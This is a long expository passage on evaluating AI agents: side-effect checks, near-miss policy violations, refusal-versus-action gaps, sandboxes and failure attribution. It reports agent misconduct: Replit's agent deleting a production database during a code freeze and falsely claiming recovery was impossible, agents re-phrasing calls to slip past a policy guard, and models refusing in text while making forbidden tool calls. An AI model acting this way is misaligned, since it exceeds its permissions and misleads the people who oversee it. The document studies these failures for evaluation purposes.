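The method works only if the task has exactly one correct outcome. If a customer doesn't care which card receives the refund, two final states are acceptable. Yao and colleagues therefore wrote each set of instructions, ran an agent on it, read the result and removed ambiguities until they were satisfied. They ran every shop task more than 40 times with GPT-4 Turbo and inspected the tasks with low success rates.

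### Testing for required and unwanted changes

AppWorld, a benchmark in which agents operate simulated everyday apps, checks database changes with a separate set of tests for each task. *Finding Side-Effect Loopholes in AppWorld and WorkArena Verifiers* (Abrich, 2026) describes a task in which the agent must request money from coworkers who haven't paid their share of a dinner. One test checks for a new payment request to each of the right people. Others check which tables changed and whether the agent edited or deleted any existing requests.

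The same approach can be applied to the refund. Suppose an agent refunds the duplicate charge, C2, but also cancels an order that belongs to another customer:

| Record | Before | Target | After the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charge C1, amount refunded | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Charge C2, amount refunded | $0 | $49.99 | $49.99 |
| Order 881, status | delivered | delivered | delivered |
| Order 882 (another customer), status | awaiting dispatch | awaiting dispatch | cancelled |

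Let R be the set of changes that the task requires and D the set of changes between the first and last columns of data. Then

$$\text{missing work} = R \setminus D, \qquad \text{side effects} = D \setminus R$$

R contains only the refund of C2. D contains that refund and the cancellation of order 882, so no work is missing and the cancellation is the only side effect. A metric that scores the reply would pass this run, and so would a test that checks only charge C2. A comparison of the whole database would fail it, as would a test that forbids changes to other customers' orders.

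Some differences are harmless. Two correct refunds made a second apart have different timestamps, and the system may give them different reference numbers. The tester has to exclude such fields from the comparison, but excluding too many can hide a real side effect.

Abrich checked how well AppWorld's tests find unwanted changes by altering correct runs of 48 tasks by hand. The tests rejected all 168 altered runs in which work was missing or wrong, but they missed some repeated actions. The 48 tasks came from 16 templates. In 11 of these, repeating the last data-changing call caused no further recorded change. In the other five it did, and the tests rejected the repeat in three templates but accepted it in two, which together cover six tasks. One of the two was the dinner task, where a coworker received the same payment request twice. The tests accepted this because they matched requests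 to people without counting the requests.

With a count added to each, the two sets of tests caught all six duplicates and still passed every correct run. Abrich chose the alterations after reading the tests' code, so the results don't show how common such gaps are. But the mistake is realistic, since AppWorld's own baseline agents sent the same payment request call twice in each of 29 failed runs.

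Abrich found a similar gap in WorkArena, where agents fill in forms in business software. When WorkArena's check was called once, after the form was submitted, it passed all 36 runs in which the agent had also filled in a field that the task didn't mention. The check relied on a script in the web page to notice extra entries, but submitting the form replaced that page with a new one.

### What the final state leaves out

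Even a complete comparison of databases covers only the start and end of a run. Suppose the agent refunds the wrong charge, notices, reverses the refund and then issues the right one. The balances match the target, but the customer may have received three confusing emails. The agent might also email one customer's address to another customer. The tester can include sent messages in the comparison if the test environment keeps a list of them. If the mail tool only returns "sent" and stores nothing, the final state does not show the message, though the trajectory still contains the tool call.

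Sensitive data can also leak into a file that the tester never opens. In *Evaluating Skills, Not Just Agents*, Kevin, Raghavan and colleagues (2026) at the chip company NVIDIA study skills, which are packages of instructions and scripts that an agent loads when it needs them. One public skill prepares transcripts of agents' work, and the researchers planted a fake access key to test whether it removed secrets. The skill's script left the key in an intermediate file, and the agent removed it only from the final file.

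This run scored a perfect 1.0 on both of the study's accuracy measures, and so did a run without the skill, which had left no key behind. The difference showed up only in a separate check of the intermediate files. This single pair of runs shows that a check of the final result can miss such a leak, but not how often that happens.

An agent can also reach the right outcome by luck. *Near-Miss* (Rabinovich, Boaz and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an airline that lets customers cancel within 24 hours of booking. A customer says that they booked this morning, and the agent cancels without checking the date. The final database is correct if the customer is telling the truth, but the same behaviour would break the policy if they were not.

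Rabinovich and colleagues call this a near-miss. Let F be the facts that the policy requires the agent to check before a data-changing call a, and K the facts contained in earlier tool results. Then

$$a \text{ is a near-miss} \iff \text{the outcome is correct and } F(a) \not\subseteq K(a)$$

The customer's own statements don't count towards K. SafeActBench similarly requires evidence before action, but here the researchers applied the rule to runs that had already passed an existing benchmark.

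To find near-misses automatically, the detector uses ToolGuard, which turns a written policy into code. For the cancellation rule, the code looks up the booking and compares its date with the current time. The detector replays this code for every data-changing call in a finished run. Whenever the code looks something up, the detector searches the earlier part of the trajectory for the same lookup or another one that returns the same information. If it finds neither, it flags the data-changing call.

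The study ran six models on 50 airline tasks from a corrected version of τ²-bench, four times each. The last two columns give near-misses as a percentage of all runs and of runs with at least one data-changing call:

| Model | Runs with a data-changing call | Near-misses, all runs | Near-misses, data-changing runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 chat | 98 | 8.5% | 17.3% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 97 | 7.0% | 14.4% |
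| Gemini 3 Pro | 85 | 6.0% | 14.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 116 | 7.0% | 12.1% |
| GPT-oss-120b | 93 | 4.0% | 8.6% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 144 | 6.1% | 8.4% |

Qwen's low near-miss rate in the last column is misleading. Qwen made data-changing calls in far more runs than the other models, often when it should not have, which increased the rate's denominator. Across the models, the most common omission was failing to check that a customer's new flight was still available before making the change.

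The detector's accuracy depends heavily on its search code. One researcher read about 400 runs and marked the near-misses by hand. Code written by Claude Sonnet 4 found exactly the same near-misses, a rate of 7% for both agents in this check. Code written by GPT-5.1-Codex from the same instructions reported rates of 17% and 20%, because it often missed lookups the agent had made. The main results use the accurate version, but they cover only one set of airline rules, and language models also wrote the policy code.

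Two follow-up papers count calls instead of runs. In *PolicyGuide* (2026), a plain agent skipped a required lookup before 25.4% of the data-changing calls in its passing airline runs, and before 47.6% in the shop runs. *PolicyGuard* (2026) reports rates of 14.7 to 33.8% for three agents. It also found that the rates rose when ToolGuard blocked calls that broke the policy. This is probably because an agent can change the arguments of a blocked call until it gets through, without looking up the missing information.

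Some passing runs may break the policy. *Soteria* (2026) describes a run in which a customer asked GPT-5.4-mini to cancel two bookings. The agent upgraded one of them to business class, which made it eligible for cancellation, and then cancelled both. The run got full marks on τ²-bench, but the paper counts the upgrade as a workaround that the policy doesn't allow. The complete match with the target suggests that the target also included the upgrade, in which case the benchmark's writers read the policy differently. Yao and colleagues mention a clearer case, in which an agent returns an item without first asking the customer to confirm, as the shop's policy requires, and can still get a reward of 1.

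To catch such cases, the tester has to score the trajectory as well as the outcome. In a refund example from Anthropic's guide, the ticket must be resolved and the refund processed, and the agent must have verified the customer's identity, kept the refund to $100 or less and sent a confirmation. *Willful Disobedience*, by Sharma, Barke and Zorn, presents a tool that extracts rules from an agent's instructions and checks the agent's trajectory against them, so the tester doesn't have to write every rule by hand.

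### Refusing in words and acting anyway

Tests of whether a model refuses harmful requests are often single-turn. The tester sends a request and checks whether the text of the reply declines it. Two studies from 2026 measured how often a refusal in the text comes with a harmful tool call.

In *Mind the GAP*, Cartagena and Teixeira (2026) gave six models tools and harmful requests in fields such as finance, law and medicine. The tools were mock-ups that recorded each attempted call. Among the runs where the model refused the request in its final reply, the researchers counted how many also contained a forbidden call.

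| System prompt | Lowest share of refusals with a forbidden call | Highest share |
|---|---|---|
| Encourages tool use | 7.2% (Claude Sonnet 4.5) | 79.3% (GPT-5.2) |
| Adds safety instructions | 1.0% (Claude Sonnet 4.5) | 31.3% (DeepSeek V3.2) |

Some of these runs are less alarming than others, because in most of the fields any call that accessed the sensitive records counted as forbidden. An agent that opened the records, recognised the problem and declined to share them would count the same as one that exported them while saying it refused. Opening a patient's file without permission is still a breach of privacy, though, and a test that scores only the final reply would record a safe refusal in both cases.

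Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Beyond Text*, compared separate runs. They sent five open models matched versions of 384 harmful requests, one as an ordinary chat message and another with tools available. The last column covers only the requests that the model had refused in chat:

| Model | Refused in chat | Unsafe call when given tools |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 75.3% | 51.9% |
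| Mistral-7B | 43.5% | 28.7% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 76.0% | 22.9% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 63.3% | 13.2% |
| Command R 7B | 66.7% | 9.8% |

Qwen3-14B and Llama-3.1-70B refused almost equally often in chat, but Qwen's refusals were more than twice as likely to turn into unsafe calls. Command R's low figure may be a poor measure of its judgement, because it called a tool for only 11% of the harmful requests and all of those calls were unsafe.

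The two versions of a request had the same intent, but the version with tools also named the tools to use. The gap therefore combines the effect of having tools with the effect of a more specific request. The models were also fairly small or old, so the figures don't carry over to current ones. A tester would need to measure tool calls directly for any model that will have access to tools.

### A database deleted during a code freeze

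In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of the business software community SaaStr, was building an application with Replit's AI agent when the agent deleted a live database. Fortune (2025) reports that the project was under a code freeze, meaning nothing in the live system was supposed to change. The deletion erased data on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies.

The agent acknowledged the deletion when Lemkin questioned it, but gave him false information about the damage. In posts quoted by LatestLY, Lemkin wrote that it had told him a rollback was impossible because every version of the database was gone. He tried the rollback anyway, and according to the software engineer Vanlightly, it restored the data. The agent had also reportedly produced fake data and made up test results, according to the AI Incident Database's *SaaStr* page. The Stack reports that Replit's chief executive,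 Amjad Masad, called the incident "unacceptable" and announced fixes.

Most of the detail comes from Lemkin's own posts, and these reports include no full technical account of the run. Even so, the incident is an unusual case of an agent's report not matching its action, because agents often claim too much success and this one overstated the damage. Someone who relied on its message would have given up on recoverable data.

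### Sandboxes and emulated tools

To find out safely what an agent might damage, a tester needs a sandbox, which is an isolated environment such as a container or virtual machine with made-up data and restricted network access. The agent can run real commands there without affecting anything outside. The software restores the same starting state before each run, because otherwise changes left over from one run would look like side effects of the next. Abrich's method also requires a correct reference run and a way to inspect the data independently of the benchmark's own tests.

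Testers can also replace real tools with simulated ones. τ-bench's tools are Python functions that read and change a small database. Its shop has 500 customers, 50 products and 1,000 orders, and Yao and colleagues kept the data and rules as simple as they could. The mock tools in *Mind the GAP* are simpler still and return all their prepared data whatever the agent asks for. ToolEmu has a language model write the tools' responses, as StableToolBench does when a live service fails. ToolEmu also uses a model to judge how risky the agent's behaviour was, and Cartagena and Teixeira cite only moderate agreement between that judge and people (a kappa of 0.478).

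An isolated environment can lack services that the agent needs. Some skills in the NVIDIA study relied on internal company systems that the sandbox couldn't reach, so their scripts returned network errors. Kevin and colleagues treat the success scores for these skills as lower bounds.

The sandbox's tools may also be stricter or more lenient than the real ones. Reddy and colleagues tested software that checks each call that would change data against the policy before it runs. The software helped with the airline tasks, where the tools allowed forbidden changes, but added little in a shop whose tools enforced their own rules. The same careless agent could therefore do harm in one system and only get error messages in another. A tester who wants to measure the agent's judgement should record what it attempts, while a company deciding whether to deploy it also needs to know what its own systems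 would block.

A sandbox that doesn't simulate timeouts also can't show whether an agent handles them correctly. In τ-bench, the same call on the same database always gives the same result. But a real payment can go through even though the connection times out before the confirmation arrives, and an agent that retries then pays twice.

Recovery is also hard to test. A sandbox could have shown that an agent might delete a database during a code freeze, but checking the agent's claim that the data could not be recovered would also have required a working copy of Replit's backup system.

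## Finding the cause of a failure

Checking the environment can show that an agent failed, but a developer also needs to know what to change to repair it. Diagnosis means finding a change that would have turned the failure into a success, which may be at an earlier step than the one where the error becomes visible. Suppose an agent searches for order 818 instead of 881, finds nothing, and tells the customer there was no double charge. The error becomes visible in the last message, but rewriting that message would not return the money, whereas searching for the right order would have.

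Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, turn this idea into a definition. Let Z be 1 if a run fails and 0 if it succeeds. Take a failed run τ, replace the mistake at step t with a correct step, and let the run continue correctly from there. Then

$$t \text{ is decisive} \iff Z(\tau) = 1 \ \text{ and } \ Z\big(\tau^{(t)}\big) = 0$$

where the second run is the corrected one. If several steps qualify, the earliest counts as the cause. A single-turn test has no earlier steps to replace, so the tester changes the prompt instead.

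### Tracing an error in a single-turn test

Suppose a model labels the film review "The plot is not boring" as negative, while the reference label is positive. The tester has one sentence and one word to read, and the obvious suspicion is that the model missed the "not". Small edits can test this:

| Review | Right label | Model's label |
|---|---|---|
| The plot is not boring | positive | negative |
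| The plot is boring | negative | negative |
| The plot is not dull | positive | negative |
| The plot is gripping | positive | positive |

Suppose a model wrongly labels "not boring" as negative. The tester removes "not", which reverses the meaning, but the label stays the same. It also stays the same when the tester replaces "boring" with "dull", so the word "boring" isn't the problem. The model labels a plainly positive version correctly. Together, these results suggest that it has trouble with negation. Each edit takes one query, and the tester has no database to reset between edits.

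One sentence could still be a fluke. The tester can sort the model's errors into categories, such as negation, sarcasm and mixed opinions, and then try more reviews of each kind. If the items are independent and the model gets a share p of n items wrong, the standard error of that share is

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

Suppose the model mislabels 40 of 200 reviews that contain a negation and 16 of 200 that don't. The error rates are 20% and 8%, with standard errors of 2.8 and 1.9 percentage points. The standard error of the difference is the square root of the sum of their squares, or 3.4 points, so a gap of 12 points is very unlikely to be due to chance. This calculation assumes that the items are independent. Ten rewordings of one review provide less evidence than ten different reviews, because a model that mislabels one version will probably mislabel the others.

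These edits show which part of the input causes the failure, but they don't explain what happens inside the model. Its training data may have contained too few negated sentences, or it may encode the "not" and lose it later in its computation. The results of the edits are consistent with both explanations.

The reference label may also be wrong, as it was for 173 of the IMDB reviews. If a model classifies those reviews correctly and agrees with 97% of all the IMDB labels, 173 of its 750 apparent errors (23%) are errors in the labels.

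### What an agent run adds

The cause of a failure can lie in many more places in an agent run than in a single-turn answer. Barke, Goyal and colleagues (2026) annotated 170 failed runs by hand for *AgentRx*. The median length was 36 steps for shop tasks from τ-bench and 33 for Magentic-One, a system in which one agent directs others that browse the web, read files and run code. The 44 Magentic-One runs contained 295 failures, an average of nearly seven each, and the agents recovered from some. Annotating a run took 20 to 24 minutes on average, depending on the kind of task.

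An agent's error often becomes visible only several steps after it occurs. In an example from *DeFA* (2026), a method for tracing failures, one agent retrieves a table of film rankings at step 12, another uses it to compare two rankings at step 16, and the system reports the resulting count, which is wrong, at step 19. According to both the method and the human label, the cause is at step 16.

Error messages are an unreliable guide to failures. In *Lightweight, Rubric-Guided Trajectory Evaluation for Production AI Agents*, Phan, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried rules that looked for warnings and errors in each step's output. The rules flagged 25 of 44 failed Magentic-One runs and only 9 of 29 failed shop runs.

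Chance also has more opportunities to affect the result. Oh, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification in LLM Agents*, add up the uncertainty from every part of a run. If U measures uncertainty (as entropy, for example), h is the record, a the agent's step, o what comes back from the user or a tool, and s the state of the environment, then the uncertainty of a run with T steps is

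$$U(\text{run}) = U(\text{request}) + \sum_{t=1}^{T}\big[\,U(a_t \mid h_t) + U(o_t \mid a_t, s_t)\,\big]$$

A single-turn test has only the request and one answer. In an agent run, the user and the tools add their own uncertainty at every step, so a rerun can take a different route for reasons unrelated to the developer's fix.

The agent's own uncertainty doesn't reliably identify failures either. Oh and colleagues tried to tell failed runs from successful ones on τ²-bench, using two models' token probabilities and stated confidence. The results ranged from 0.47 to 0.69, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

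Sometimes the cause is outside the model. In the runs that Barke and colleagues examined, safety policies or access restrictions caused 20.5% of the Magentic-One failures. System faults, such as an unreachable service, caused 14.3% of the failures of Flash, an agent system that investigates problems in cloud services. Missing information about what the user wanted accounted for a third of the τ-bench failures. τ-bench simulates its users, so the agent may have failed to ask or the simulator may have failed to answer, and the category covers both cases.

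SafeActBench could show where its runs failed because it lists the evidence that each action requires. Most logs have no such list, so someone has to judge each step.

### Asking a model to find the failing step

That work is slow, and several groups have tried to automate it. Zhang and colleagues built Who&When, a set of 184 logs of failed runs by 127 multi-agent systems on research questions and web tasks. Software assembled most of these systems, and their logs have at most 10 steps. The rest of the logs come from Magentic-One and have up to 130 steps. Three experts spent 84 hours labelling the responsible agent and the decisive step in each failure, and were unsure about 15 to 30% of their labels before they discussed them.

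GPT-4o then read the logs to find the cause of each failure. It named the right agent 53.5% of the time when it read the whole log at once. It was best at finding the right step when it read the log one step at a time, but it succeeded only 14.2% of the time. On the longest logs, its accuracy at finding the step fell to almost zero.

Newer models do much better. Zheng, Wu and colleagues repeated the task in October 2026 (*A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, 2026). The table shows the share of logs in which each model found the exact step. The GPT-4o figures are from the version of the original study in which the model also received the correct answer to the task.

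| | Short logs | Long logs |
|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 19.1% | 4.2% |
| GPT-4o, whole log at once | 12.5% | 5.3% |
| GPT-4o, one step at a time | 25.5% | 7.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 42.9% | 28.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 50.8% | 25.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 52.4% | 35.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 46.0% | 39.3% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 50.8% | 35.7% |

The comparison across years is rough because the set-ups differ. The newer figures for long logs are all multiples of 1/28, so they seem to come from only 28 logs. With that sample size, a score of 35.7% has a standard error of 9 points, so the ranking of the newer models is unreliable. The improvement since GPT-4o is too large to be due to chance, but even the best model missed the exact step in about six of ten long logs. Claude Opus 5 named the right agent in 82% of the long logs.

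A model's internal activity may also contain more information about the failing step than its answers do. Zheng and colleagues trained simple classifiers on this activity in small open models. With the best prompt tested, Qwen 7B identified the right step in 14.3% of the short logs, while the classifier identified it in 47.6%. However, the classifier was trained on labelled runs, so it may have learned where in a run mistakes usually occur.

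*TRAIL* (Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) sets a harder task, in which a model has to find the errors in a run and give the location and type of each. The benchmark has 148 runs on research questions and software repairs, in which experts marked 841 errors. The best of eight models, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 18% on the research runs and 5% on the software runs, about 11% overall. Length was part of the problem, since the software logs averaged more than 600,000 tokens and three of the models couldn't process them.

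*TRAIL* also shows why a list of errors doesn't by itself identify the cause of a failure. Formatting errors and ignored instructions made up 42% of the total, but many had little impact. Failures of outside services were rare but could end a run.

An approximate location may be enough, since a developer can read a few steps on either side. Phan and colleagues shortened each log to a fixed length and had GPT-5-mini list the likely failing steps in a single call. In the 43 Magentic-One runs where the model reported a problem, 64 of the 77 failures that people had marked were within three steps of one it listed. This measure is lenient, because a judge that lists more steps has more chances to be close to a marked one. Checking 73 runs, including the shop tasks, cost about 42 cents.

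### When several steps could be the cause

The low scores partly reflect doubtful labels. In the refund example, the definition used for Who&When picks the first step, the search for the wrong order. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) instead uses the earliest point at which failure becomes inevitable. That would be the second step, where the agent gives up, because until then it could still have reread the customer's message. Both answers are useful because they suggest different fixes, copying the order number more carefully at the first step and checking it at the second when the search finds nothing.

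Experts disagree for similar reasons. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports that three experts independently marked every failing step in 289 logs and differed in up to about 60% of cases. One expert might expect an agent to search the web first, while another would accept an agent that starts by writing code. The paper argues that models look bad at diagnosis largely because earlier benchmarks accept only one answer. Several diagnoses sampled from a model matched the range of expert views well. Accepting several answers makes the test easier, though, and a developer still has to choose which repair to try.

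In *DoVer*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) reviewed 29 Who&When cases and found the label uncertain in 14. In nine of these, the system had made several attempts at the task, each with its own mistake. In seven, the reviewers found no clear error at the labelled step. GPT-5 agreed with the label in 7% of the uncertain cases and 53% of the other 15. Doubtful labels therefore explain part of the low scores, but GPT-5 still missed almost half of the clear cases.

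Using strict shared rules, the annotators who worked with Barke and colleagues reached an average agreement (kappa) of 0.89 on 30 runs. This shows that people can apply the rules consistently, but not that changing the step they chose would have made the run succeed.

Some taxonomies label the whole run instead of picking out one step. The best known is MAST, from 2025, which divides the failures of multi-agent systems into failures before, during and after execution. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) applies it to agents' investigations and reports rates of 15.7% for repeating steps, 11.8% for disobeying the task, 9.1% for verifying a result incorrectly and 6.8% for failing to ask for clarification. These labels describe behaviour but don't establish what caused a failure. An agent can repeat a search harmlessly, so the developer also needs to know how often the same behaviour occurs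 in successful runs.

Broad categories of failure are fairly easy to find. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) sorted 3,211 failed runs into 6 main categories, 11 subcategories and 26 detailed labels. Random samples of 50 runs were enough to find all the categories and subcategories, but finding nearly all the detailed labels took about 2,000 runs. The detailed labels are also harder to assign. In *MAESTRO* (2026), LLM judges given the same inputs and definitions disagreed about the detailed causes of failures.

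### Replaying a run with one change

A developer can test a diagnosis by changing the suspected step and running the agent again from there. Ma and colleagues built a system that does this automatically. It divides a failed run into separate attempts, proposes a faulty step in each, edits the plan or instruction at that point, and reruns the rest. With Magentic-One, this turned 18% of the failures on one set of tasks and 28% on another into successes. The system confirmed or refuted 30 to 60% of the proposed causes. The others were unresolved, because a rerun that fails again refutes the diagnosis only if the agent followed the edited instruction.

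A rerun can also succeed by luck. If an agent completes a task 30% of the time, some reruns will succeed even when the edit does nothing. An edit is good evidence of the cause only if edited reruns succeed more often than unedited ones.

*What If LLMs Ate Their Words* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) included such a control in a study of ordinary conversations. Sinha and colleagues had shown, by planting errors in running totals, that a bad history can lower accuracy on average. Li and colleagues wanted to find out which of a model's own replies had lowered it. They tested five models on 627 instructions, covering six kinds of task, that Laban and colleagues had split into pieces. After a conversation ended, they replaced all the model's earlier replies with "Acknowledged", left the user's messages unchanged, and had the model write its final answer again.

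Removing the models' earlier replies raised the average score by 0.027 on a scale from 0 to 1 (95% confidence interval 0.013 to 0.041) over 2,973 conversations. Splitting the instruction had lowered scores by between 0.137 and 0.224, so this recovered only a small part of the loss. Removing them raised scores on API calls by 0.223 but lowered scores on programming by 0.133, perhaps because earlier replies often contain useful code. Among tasks with a right or wrong answer, 303 of 595 failures became successes, and 195 of 1,329 successes became failures.

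Shorter histories don't seem to explain the change. In a subset of 264 conversations, the researchers also repeated "Acknowledged" to match the original reply's word count. Scores rose by 0.068, compared with 0.069 when the word appeared only once.

Li and colleagues then looked for the replies that mattered by replacing one reply at a time and having the model rewrite everything after it. They considered only the 977 conversations in which the model had done clearly worse than with the full instruction. Before scoring any edits, they chose up to eight of these for each combination of model and task, 237 in all. At least one edit helped in 151 of the 237, or 63.7%.

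That share applies only to failures on tasks that the model could do better with the full instruction. Each conversation also had several chances to count toward it, since there were about six edits in each. If every edit had a 10% chance of appearing to help by luck, 47% of the conversations would contain at least one such edit.

The control covered 219 edits across 40 conversations with Qwen3-14B. For each edit, the model also rewrote everything after the original, unedited reply. The edited versions scored 0.085 higher on average than these reruns, with a confidence interval from 0.027 to 0.154. Some of the original replies therefore lowered the score, at least with this model. But 127 of the edits scored the same as the rerun, and 35 scored worse.

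Single results were not fully repeatable. The researchers reran 60 edits with large effects twice each at a temperature of 0, and only 43 had the same kind of effect all three times. A developer who tries an edit once could easily draw the wrong conclusion.

Many conversations also had no unique cause of failure. In 100 of the 151 conversations where an edit helped, more than one edit did. A reply's distance from the end of the conversation was almost useless for predicting whether replacing it would help. Li and colleagues also looked inside Qwen3-14B, but the internal changes that accompanied helpful edits differed from task to task. A successful replay, like the edits to the film review, can locate a problem without explaining how it arises in the model.

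Replay is harder with an agent that uses tools because the tester has to restore files and databases to their state just before the edited step. This is simple in a simulated shop but may be impossible with a live website. Recorded replies may also no longer fit what the agent does after the edit, as in Laskar and colleagues' closed-loop replay.

### How much good logs help

A log can also make diagnosis easier. A single wrong answer about a refund may contain no trace of what caused it, but the agent's log shows a search for order 818 right after a message about order 881. Someone reading the log could spot that mistake faster than the tester found the trouble with negation.

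Chen and colleagues measured how much the log matters. They collected 220 failed runs from three agent systems and recorded the instructions, the exact input to every step, the tool results and the design of the system. Logs such as those in Who&When contain mainly the agents' outputs. The researchers estimate that in at least 21% of the Who&When cases, a developer couldn't reliably find the cause from those outputs. Their own results compare three levels of evidence, in each case with the correct answer to the task available:

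| Evidence | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs only | 54% | 17% |
| Complete log | 66% | 30% |
| Complete log and reruns | 67% | 33% |

Complete logs nearly doubled the accuracy in identifying the failing step, but the diagnosis was still wrong about two thirds of the time. Better logging therefore narrows the gap with single-turn tests without closing it. The study used models such as Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o, and newer ones would probably do better with the same logs.

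Early mistakes were the hardest to find in Magentic-One's runs. Accuracy was 8% when the decisive step was in the first third of the run, 19% in the middle third and 52% in the last. Chen and colleagues suggest that a bad plan may look reasonable until later steps fail, while a late mistake often leaves a clear contradiction nearby.

Once the developer has used a log to find a suspect step, they can run the model many times on the record up to that step. The step then becomes a single-turn item, with the agent's history as the prompt. If the model swaps the digits of the order number in 4 of 200 attempts, its error rate at that step is 2%, with a standard error of 1 percentage point. The developer can then edit the prompt and measure whether the rate falls.

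## Whether single-turn scores predict how agents perform

Single-turn items can measure how often a model makes a particular mistake. They would be far more useful if their scores also predicted how well the model would do as an agent, because running agents is slow and expensive.

A number can predict an ability without measuring it. In a primary school, shoe size predicts reading scores because older children have bigger feet and have had more lessons, but it doesn't measure reading, and giving a child bigger shoes won't improve their reading. Similarly, a multiple-choice exam can't measure whether an agent refunds the right customer, but its score may still predict how often the agent does so if the same models tend to be good at both.

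### PACE: 100 short questions in place of an agent run

*PACE* (Song, Sutawika and colleagues, 2026) provides the strongest evidence that single-turn scores predict how agents perform. It collects the scores of 14 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, on 19 non-agentic benchmarks and 4 agentic ones. The agentic benchmarks are GAIA (research questions), SWE-Bench Verified (fixing bugs in real software), SWE-Bench Multimodal (similar work with screenshots and diagrams) and SWT-Bench (writing tests that expose a reported bug). Every agent ran in the same harness, OpenHands.

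The two kinds of test differ greatly in price. These are the estimated costs per item for Claude Sonnet 4.5:

| Benchmark | Kind | Cost per item |
|---|---|---|
| HumanEval (programming) | non-agentic | $0.004 |
| MMLU (exam questions) | non-agentic | $0.006 |
| BFCL (function calls) | non-agentic | $0.008 |
| BEIR (document search), the most expensive of the 19 | non-agentic | $0.121 |
| GAIA | agentic | $0.38 |
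| SWT-Bench | agentic | $0.98 |
| SWE-Bench Verified | agentic | $1.19 |
| SWE-Bench Multimodal | agentic | $1.89 |

PACE selects 100 items for each agentic benchmark from a pool of more than 44,000. It rates every item on relevance and leverage. Relevance is the strength of the rank correlation between models' scores on the item and their scores on the agentic benchmark. Leverage is how much the item contributes to the main patterns of difference between models across the whole pool. PACE chooses some items by relevance alone and the rest by relevance multiplied by leverage.

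A regression then turns a model's scores on the selected items into a predicted agent score. If x is the model's score on item j and w the item's weight, the basic form is

$$\hat{y} = \sum_{j=1}^{100} w_j x_j$$

The regression uses the weights that minimize squared error on models whose agent scores are known. PACE makes one prediction from each group of items and takes a weighted average of the two predictions.

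With 14 models and thousands of items, many combinations of items fit the known scores perfectly by chance, so PACE rates each item separately. Lasso, a standard method that chooses items and weights together, was off by an average of 0.5 points for the models used to fit it and 5.7 points for a model it had not seen. PACE's average errors were 2.9 points for the models used to fit it and 3.8 points for an unseen model.

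The errors for unseen models come from leaving out one model at a time, selecting the items and fitting the weights with the other 13, and predicting the missing score:

| Agentic benchmark | Average error, in points | Rank correlation | Pairs of models ordered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA | 5.8 | 0.79 | 83% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | 2.1 | 0.67 | 79% |
| SWE-Bench Multimodal | 2.2 | 0.89 | 85% |
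| SWT-Bench | 5.1 | 0.89 | 90% |
| Average | 3.8 | 0.81 | 84% |

At the listed prices, running all 430 SWT-Bench tasks costs about $421, and running the 100 items that predict the result costs about 80 cents. Song and colleagues put the cost of PACE at well under 1% of a full agent evaluation, though for GAIA, the cheapest of the four benchmarks, it is slightly more than 1% at those prices. Predicting equally well from a random sample of the agent tasks costs roughly 100 times as much as PACE.

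Test items can predict performance on a task without measuring the skill it requires. The items selected for SWT-Bench, a task that consists of writing code, are 56 planning problems from PlanBench and 44 questions about images, most of them about web pages. None of these items requires the model to write code, but together they put 90% of the pairs in the right order.

The results are less certain than the averages suggest. SWE-Bench Verified has the smallest error but also the lowest rank correlation, probably because the models' scores are so close together that any guess near the average would be nearly right. With only 14 models, a rank correlation of 0.67 has a 95% confidence interval from roughly 0.2 to 0.9. Ten of the models also form five pairs of close relatives, such as Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6. When PACE predicts one model in a pair, the other is still in the data, so a model from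 a new developer may be harder to predict.

### A general ability shared across tests

Scores on image questions can predict how well models write software tests because models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on most others. In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) studied this pattern in 77 open models and eight simple benchmarks. They used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sums of scores that capture most of the variation between models. The first sum, close to an overall average, captured nearly 80% of the variation, and the first three together captured about 97%.

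If S stands for a model's values on these three sums, the predicted success rate on a harder task is

$$Y \approx \sigma(\beta_1 S_1 + \beta_2 S_2 + \beta_3 S_3 + \alpha), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

where the constants α and β come from fitting the formula to models with known results. The function σ produces an S-shaped curve, so progress in general ability has little visible effect on a task at first, then a large one, then little again as the success rate nears 100%.

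Ruan and colleagues fitted such curves for two collections of agent tasks, AgentBench and AgentBoard, using weaker models. The curves accurately predicted GPT-4's scores on both and Claude-2's on AgentBench. These results were impressive for the time, but three predictions are limited evidence.

Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026) cover far more benchmarks in *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*. They gathered public scores for 84 models on 133 benchmarks, including agentic ones, though only 23% of the model-benchmark pairs had a score. Two numbers per model explained over 90% of the variation in scores on benchmarks the models had in common. When they hid known scores and predicted them from the rest, the median error was 4.6 points. In a harder test, they predicted the scores of 27 models from five scores each and data that predated each model's release, with a median error of 4.8 points.

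Single-turn scores can help predict how a model will perform as an agent even before it is able to work as one. *APTBench* (2025) tests base models, which have not yet been trained to follow instructions, on static questions about agents' work. The scores correlate with how well the finished versions of the same models do on SWE-Bench Verified.

It is less clear why the scores move together. *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, from the research organisation Epoch AI, contrasts two explanations. One underlying ability may improve everything, or developers may work on many separate skills at the same time because customers want them all. Both would produce similar tables of scores, but only a single underlying ability would make training on one skill reliably improve the rest.

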